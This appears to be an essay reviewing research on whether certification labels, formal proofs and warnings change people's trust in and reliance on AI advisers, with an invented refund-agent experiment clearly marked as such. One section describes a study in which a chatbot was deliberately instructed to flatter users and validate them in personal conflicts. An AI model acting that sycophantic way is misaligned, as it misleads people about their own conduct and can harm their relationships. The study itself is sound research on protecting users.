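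A signal is informative only if it costs a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose an audit costs the operator €50,000, a certificate brings in €200,000 of extra business, and an operator that fails can try again. With the strict auditor described earlier, who approves 95% of good agents and 10% of bad ones, an operator with a good agent expects to spend about €53,000 to pass. One with a bad agent expects to spend €500,000, so it won't apply. With the lenient auditor, who approves 99% of good agents and 80% of bad ones, the expected costs are about €51,000 and €63,000. Both operators then buy certificates, and the airline learns almost nothing from them.

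Users don't have to work any of this out, because a label can serve as a cue for a quick judgment. Psychologists distinguish this kind of judgment from weighing an argument carefully. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) adds that a label can shift the user's trust from the AI system to the institution that certified it.

### Why it might not

That shift requires an institution that the user already trusts. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The two strongest influences on their trust were the issuer's credibility and how usable the label was. One interviewee called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves. Kahdan,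 Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought a system was.

People's initial level of trust may be another obstacle. Adam and colleagues (2020) proposed a "trust tipping point" based on research on website seals. Later researchers describe it in two ways. In Tausch and colleagues' version, a label raises trust in a system only if it is below some threshold of trustworthiness. In Fischer and colleagues' version, labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do little at either extreme. Only the first version predicts that a label would help a system that looks very untrustworthy.

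### An imagined inheritance

Tausch and colleagues tested both a certificate and a mathematical proof. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an online bank's adviser invest. (Their abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but the procedure and results show that it was €100,000.) Each participant saw one of four advisers:

- an AI called FinBot, with no information about its quality
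- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, an organisation best known in Germany for inspecting cars
- FinBot with a formal proof that it worked correctly
- a human adviser, Holger Müller, with a professional certificate

The certificate text said that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. The proof text said there were "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", which is more than a real proof would justify. A real proof might show only that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

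| | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. The differences between the three AI advisers were small, opposite to the expected direction, and well within the range of chance.

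The median investment in the verified adviser was €15,000 higher than in the other two, but the differences in investment were not statistically significant either. People tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way. The mean investment was only about €4,300 higher for the verified adviser than for the unassured one. Because investments varied widely, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between €3,000 less and €12,000 more for the verified adviser. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful effect on reliance, but it provides little evidence of one. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour unconsciously, without changing the trust people report, but this seems premature because the difference in investment may be due to chance.

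People who trusted their adviser more did invest more, and trust explained about a quarter of the variation in investment. Participants also invested significantly more with the human adviser. Tausch and colleagues describe this as a comparison with all the AI advisers together, but the test figures fit a comparison with the unassured FinBot alone.

The one clear effect of assurance was that people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the unassured one. They had learned almost nothing about how the adviser chose investments, so the proof may have made them feel they understood it when they mostly didn't.

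None of these results shows whether people relied more on AI when it was better. FinBot offered everyone the same portfolio, and participants invested imaginary money, so nobody could invest well or badly.

### After a gain or a loss

Tausch and colleagues then told participants how their investment had performed over five imaginary years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year, which would turn €10,000 into about €16,100. The other half read that it had lost 3% a year, which would leave about €8,600. Both groups read that the result was partly due to the market.

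Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a far larger effect than any assurance had. The average dependability rating was 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Yet one good or bad period in the market is weak evidence about an adviser, while a proof that the adviser respects its clients' wishes would apply to every client.

The researchers had also expected a backlash, in which people would punish an assured adviser more severely for failing, but they found no clear sign of one. The loss of trust seemed to vary between the four advisers (p = 0.038), although no two differed significantly, and if anything the human lost the most trust. Mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern. The scenario may have been a weak test of backlash, because neither the certificate nor the proof had promised a profit.

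*Certified But Imperfect*, a research summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which a backlash did appear when people used the system themselves. The 644 participants worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, those given a certified system trusted it more than those given an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, which reduced their trust. So a certificate may increase trust in a new system only until people have seen how it performs.

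### Why the label studies disagree

In a study by Scharowski and colleagues, a certification label increased both trust in AI and willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, a sample representative of the Swiss census, about six hypothetical uses of AI. Three had low stakes (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three had high stakes (diagnosing illness, hiring and approving loans). The survey used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that a digital service can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria.

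*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except that people trusted the AI more if they trusted the institution that had issued the seal. Participants wanted formal verification most, although they understood the seals for it least. This fits the survey finding that most people say independent assurance would reassure them, and it suggests that wanting an assurance doesn't reliably predict whether it will change someone's mind.

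The results may differ partly because the studies showed people the labels in different ways. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, the same people judged AI with and without the label, so they could easily see what the researchers were interested in. Comparing each person's own answers also makes small effects easier to detect. Tausch and colleagues' participants saw one adviser and had nothing to compare it with. A passenger who meets a single refund agent on an airline's website is in the same position, while a manager choosing between two agents is closer to the people in Scharowski and colleagues' survey.

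Investing an inheritance is also a high-stakes decision, and both studies asked about imaginary situations, so higher stakes cannot easily explain the difference. Most Germans know TÜV, so an unfamiliar issuer is also a poor explanation for the result with FinBot's certificate.

The content of the assurance may matter more. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more easily than worries about how well the AI performs. FinBot's certificate came with a warning that it did not ensure correct results, which may have cancelled any benefit. Kahdan and colleagues found that for high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application more than one for the company's development process or management system. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system seemed most effective.

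The threshold hypothesis is a weak explanation for the FinBot result. Trust in the unassured FinBot was near the middle of the scale, where Fischer and colleagues' version predicts that a label should help most. Tausch and colleagues' version can explain the result if trust in FinBot was already above the threshold, but it doesn't specify the threshold in advance, so it can fit almost any result.

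People may also need time to become familiar with labels. Fischer and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues first found that labels had no effect on trust in online shopping, but found a strong effect years later. Perhaps shoppers had learned by then what the labels meant. If so, early experiments on AI labels may underestimate their eventual effect.

### Reading more into a seal than it says

Shoppers who respond to a seal may still misunderstand it. In the 1990s, accountants offered online shops a seal called WebTrust, which covered a shop's business and security practices. Houston and Taylor (1999) found that the seal also raised people's expectations of the products, and called this an expectation gap, like the one in financial auditing. Tausch and colleagues cite later research in which people relied too heavily on web seals and misinterpreted them.

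Users can make similar mistakes with AI labels. One of the Digital Trust Label's four categories is "reliability", and Scharowski and colleagues give the example that the provider must safeguard the continuity of its service. Most users would probably take "reliable" to mean that the answers are right, but an agent that is online all year could meet the continuity requirement while misjudging one refund in 20.

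Lay people may be especially inclined to read a certificate generously. OwnYourAI summarises a study of 15 experts and 15 lay users in which the lay users viewed AI certification more positively. The experts wanted certification of medical AI to assess the doctor and the system working together. A certificate for the system alone wouldn't show whether the doctor follows the system's advice at the right times, though a patient might well assume that it does.

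The adjective used to describe an AI could affect what people expect of it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about systems that help drivers plan, park and steer. The word made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong, how confident they would feel using it, or how much they trusted it in general. But people who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent.

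Benevolence is a quality people usually expect of other people, not of a parking assistant, so this result is evidence, though weak, for philosophers' worry that the word "trustworthy" encourages people to treat machines like people. The researchers tested 13 outcomes and found differences in two, neither of which they had predicted. If the word had no effect and the tests were independent, they would have had about a 14% chance of finding two or more differences.

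### Warnings

Unlike a certificate, a warning tells users to rely on a system less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. They had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also stated that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

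The first banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The other two reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These are small changes. A drop of 0.18 means that a typical person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57% of people who saw no label did. People who saw the warnings still felt just as understood and cared for. The warnings also did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

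The warnings' effects on perception and influence differed less than the title suggests. The two explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the statistically significant reduction of 0.11 in trust in the chatbot's performance. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and they can't rule out reductions in people's belief that they were right of up to 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the relationship, they can rule out an improvement of 0.15 from the third banner but not from the second. The warnings probably did little to protect people, but the experiment doesn't show that they had no effect.

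Even if a warning did reduce a chatbot's influence, it might not help people use AI well. Everyone in this experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so distrusting it was always sensible. The same banner above an honest chatbot could make people ignore good advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health information from language models, notes that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system instead of judging its answers better. It also cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI without affecting how much they trust it. A questionnaire about trust could therefore miss a change in reliance.

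### Does reliance follow quality?

To find out whether an assurance leads people to rely more on AI that performs better, researchers have to vary the quality of the AI and know the right answer in each case. None of the studies by Tausch, Scharowski, Dorsch and Ibrahim and their colleagues did this.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested a direct statement of an AI adviser's quality instead of a certificate. Participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying, with the adviser's help. People who had a poor adviser and didn't know it did worse than they would have alone. Once they learned how effective the adviser was, their performance recovered. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its quality.

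So the benefit came from exposing the bad adviser. A certification scheme usually can't do this directly, because it gives good systems a certificate to display but doesn't label bad ones. Passengers would have to notice that the refund agent has no certificate, know that it could have had one, and conclude that something might be wrong, which few will do while certificates are rare.

The experiment on bacterial infestations also varied how reliable the AI was. OwnYourAI reports that when the system was unreliable, people with a certified version were better at following its correct advice, and describes this as more appropriate reliance. But if a certificate made people follow all advice more often, they would follow more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a measure that distinguishes these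 effects by scoring reliance on the AI and reliance on oneself separately. A better score for reliance on the AI is an improvement only if the score for reliance on oneself doesn't get worse.

### An experiment with refund decisions

Researchers could test certificates more directly with a version of the airline's refund agent:

1. They train participants in the refund policy and pay them for each correct decision.
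2. They give each participant, at random, either a good agent that is right 95% of the time or a poor one that is right 60% of the time.
3. They also assign each participant to one of three schemes. In the first, nobody sees any certificate. In the second, a careless auditor certifies every agent. In the third, a strict auditor certifies only the good agents, and the poor ones carry a notice that they are uncertified. The certificates themselves look identical.
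4. Each participant decides 50 requests alone, sees the agent's recommendation each time and then makes a final decision. They don't learn the right answers until the end.
5. Participants rate their trust in the agent, and those who saw a certificate say what they think it covered.

The table shows invented results for participants who would get 80% of the requests right on their own, assuming that their mistakes are independent of the agent's and that, when they disagree with the agent, they can't tell which of its recommendations are right.

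| Scheme | Follow the good agent when they disagree | Follow the poor agent when they disagree | Correct with the good agent | Correct with the poor agent | Average correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No certificates | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 70% | 78.8% |
| Careless auditor | 70% | 70% | 90.5% | 66% | 78.3% |
| Strict auditor | 70% | 30% | 90.5% | 74% | 82.3% |

The careless auditor's certificate raises reliance by 20 percentage points, but people make slightly worse decisions on average than they would without it, and worse than they would with no agent. Researchers who measured only trust or reliance would wrongly count the certificate as a success. Only the strict auditor's scheme leads people to rely more on better agents.

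The researchers would need about 200 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a certificate scheme that widened the gap between reliance on good and poor agents by 10 percentage points. This assumes that individual participants' rates of following the agent typically vary by about 25 percentage points.

They should also check which recommendations people follow, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides a way to do this. Suppose a participant disagrees with the agent 20 times and follows it in eight of those cases. The researchers calculate what she would have scored if she had followed it in the eight cases where its advice looked most valuable, given the information available. If this score is below the best achievable score, she follows the agent too often or too rarely. If her actual score is even lower, she also follows it in the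 wrong cases.

A certificate can mainly help a clerk decide how often to follow the agent, because it gives the same information about every request. To follow the agent in the right cases, she needs information about each one. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues tested this with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with help from an AI system that gave a confidence score for each recommendation. When the scores were well calibrated, people's accuracy improved by 20%. An airline might therefore use a certificate to decide whether to adopt a refund agent, and confidence scores to decide which refunds a clerk should check, provided the scores separate the agent's successes from its failures.

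An experiment with 50 requests can't reproduce the experience of using an agent that errs once in 10,000 requests, because participants would almost never see it fail. In the study of bacterial infestations, people's own experience soon mattered more than the certificate. With errors as rare as the refund agent's, a certificate might influence people for much longer, whether or not that influence was warranted.

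Researchers should also test how the people who buy AI systems respond to certificates and proofs. The manager who chooses the airline's refund agent will have more time and more reason to read the audit report than passengers will. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as those who choose automated advisers for banks, may respond to a proof differently from the public. If they do, a certificate that passengers ignore could still protect them by changing which agent the airline buys.
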